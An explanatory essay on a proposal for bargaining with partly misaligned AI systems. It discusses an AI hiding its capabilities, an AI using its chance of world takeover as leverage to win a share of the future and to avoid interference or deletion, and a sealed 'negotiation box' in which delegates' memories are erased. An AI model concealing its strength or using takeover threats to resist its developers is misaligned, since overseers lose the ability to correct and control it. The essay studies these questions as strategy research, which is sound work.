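*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, starts from the fact that such a system currently does best by hiding. In its example, an AI with a 20% chance of taking over the world offers not to try if its developers leave it alone and let it have 20% of the future. If the developers then revealed defences that cut its chance to 5%, its share would fall too. An AI with a 99.9% chance might leave humanity 0.1% of the reachable universe. *Agenda* says such a deal would result from a catastrophic failure of alignment, but would still be far better for humans than a fight they would almost certainly lose.

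*Agenda* suggests a "negotiation box" to let both sides reveal secrets safely. Each side would send an AI delegate it trusted into a sealed computing environment. The delegates would compare secrets, try to agree on a settlement and announce only the result. The box would then be destroyed and the delegates' memories erased. This way, a strong AI could prove its strength without giving humans time to prepare a defence.

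*Agenda* admits that even the result would reveal something, because a settlement that favoured the AI would show everyone that it was strong. A more serious difficulty is that the human side's delegate would have to judge a strategy that no human had thought of. The delegate would need to be both clever and trustworthy, like an AI that advised a gatekeeper. The misaligned AI would also have to believe that the box was not a trap. *Agenda* proposes that developers publicly promise never to use a fake box, and keep that promise long enough for AI systems to learn about it from their training data.

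A record of keeping smaller promises would help both sides, but only while each had less to gain from breaking a promise than it would lose in reputation. An AI could keep a thousand agreements about computing time and still gain by breaking the one that stopped it from taking over, because its reputation would no longer matter once it had taken over.

Human promises may be easier to make credible than a superintelligence's. *Agenda* suggests that an independent organisation could hold money or computing power in trust for an AI and speak for its interests. If a company later deleted the AI, the organisation could still spend the money on the AI's goals. This would require courts that could enforce the company's promises, which is much less than it would take to enforce a superintelligence's.

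People might make an AI's promises credible by looking inside it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists tools for reading a system's internal workings among the ways to verify a commitment. It also suggests that a system could leave later decisions to a successor trained to follow particular rules. Governments have no comparable way to check whether a rival means what it says. But humans couldn't be confident of distinguishing a real commitment from an imitation in a system much cleverer than they are.

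*Agenda* also points out that nobody can make a deal on behalf of all humanity. A company can pay an AI from its own funds, but it can't promise that a foreign government, or its own, will leave the AI alone. The company could still make small deals about things it controlled, and each improvement in its security would let it offer less, because the AI could get less without a deal. The company would have the most bargaining power while the AI was still weak, but it would also see the least need to offer the AI anything then.
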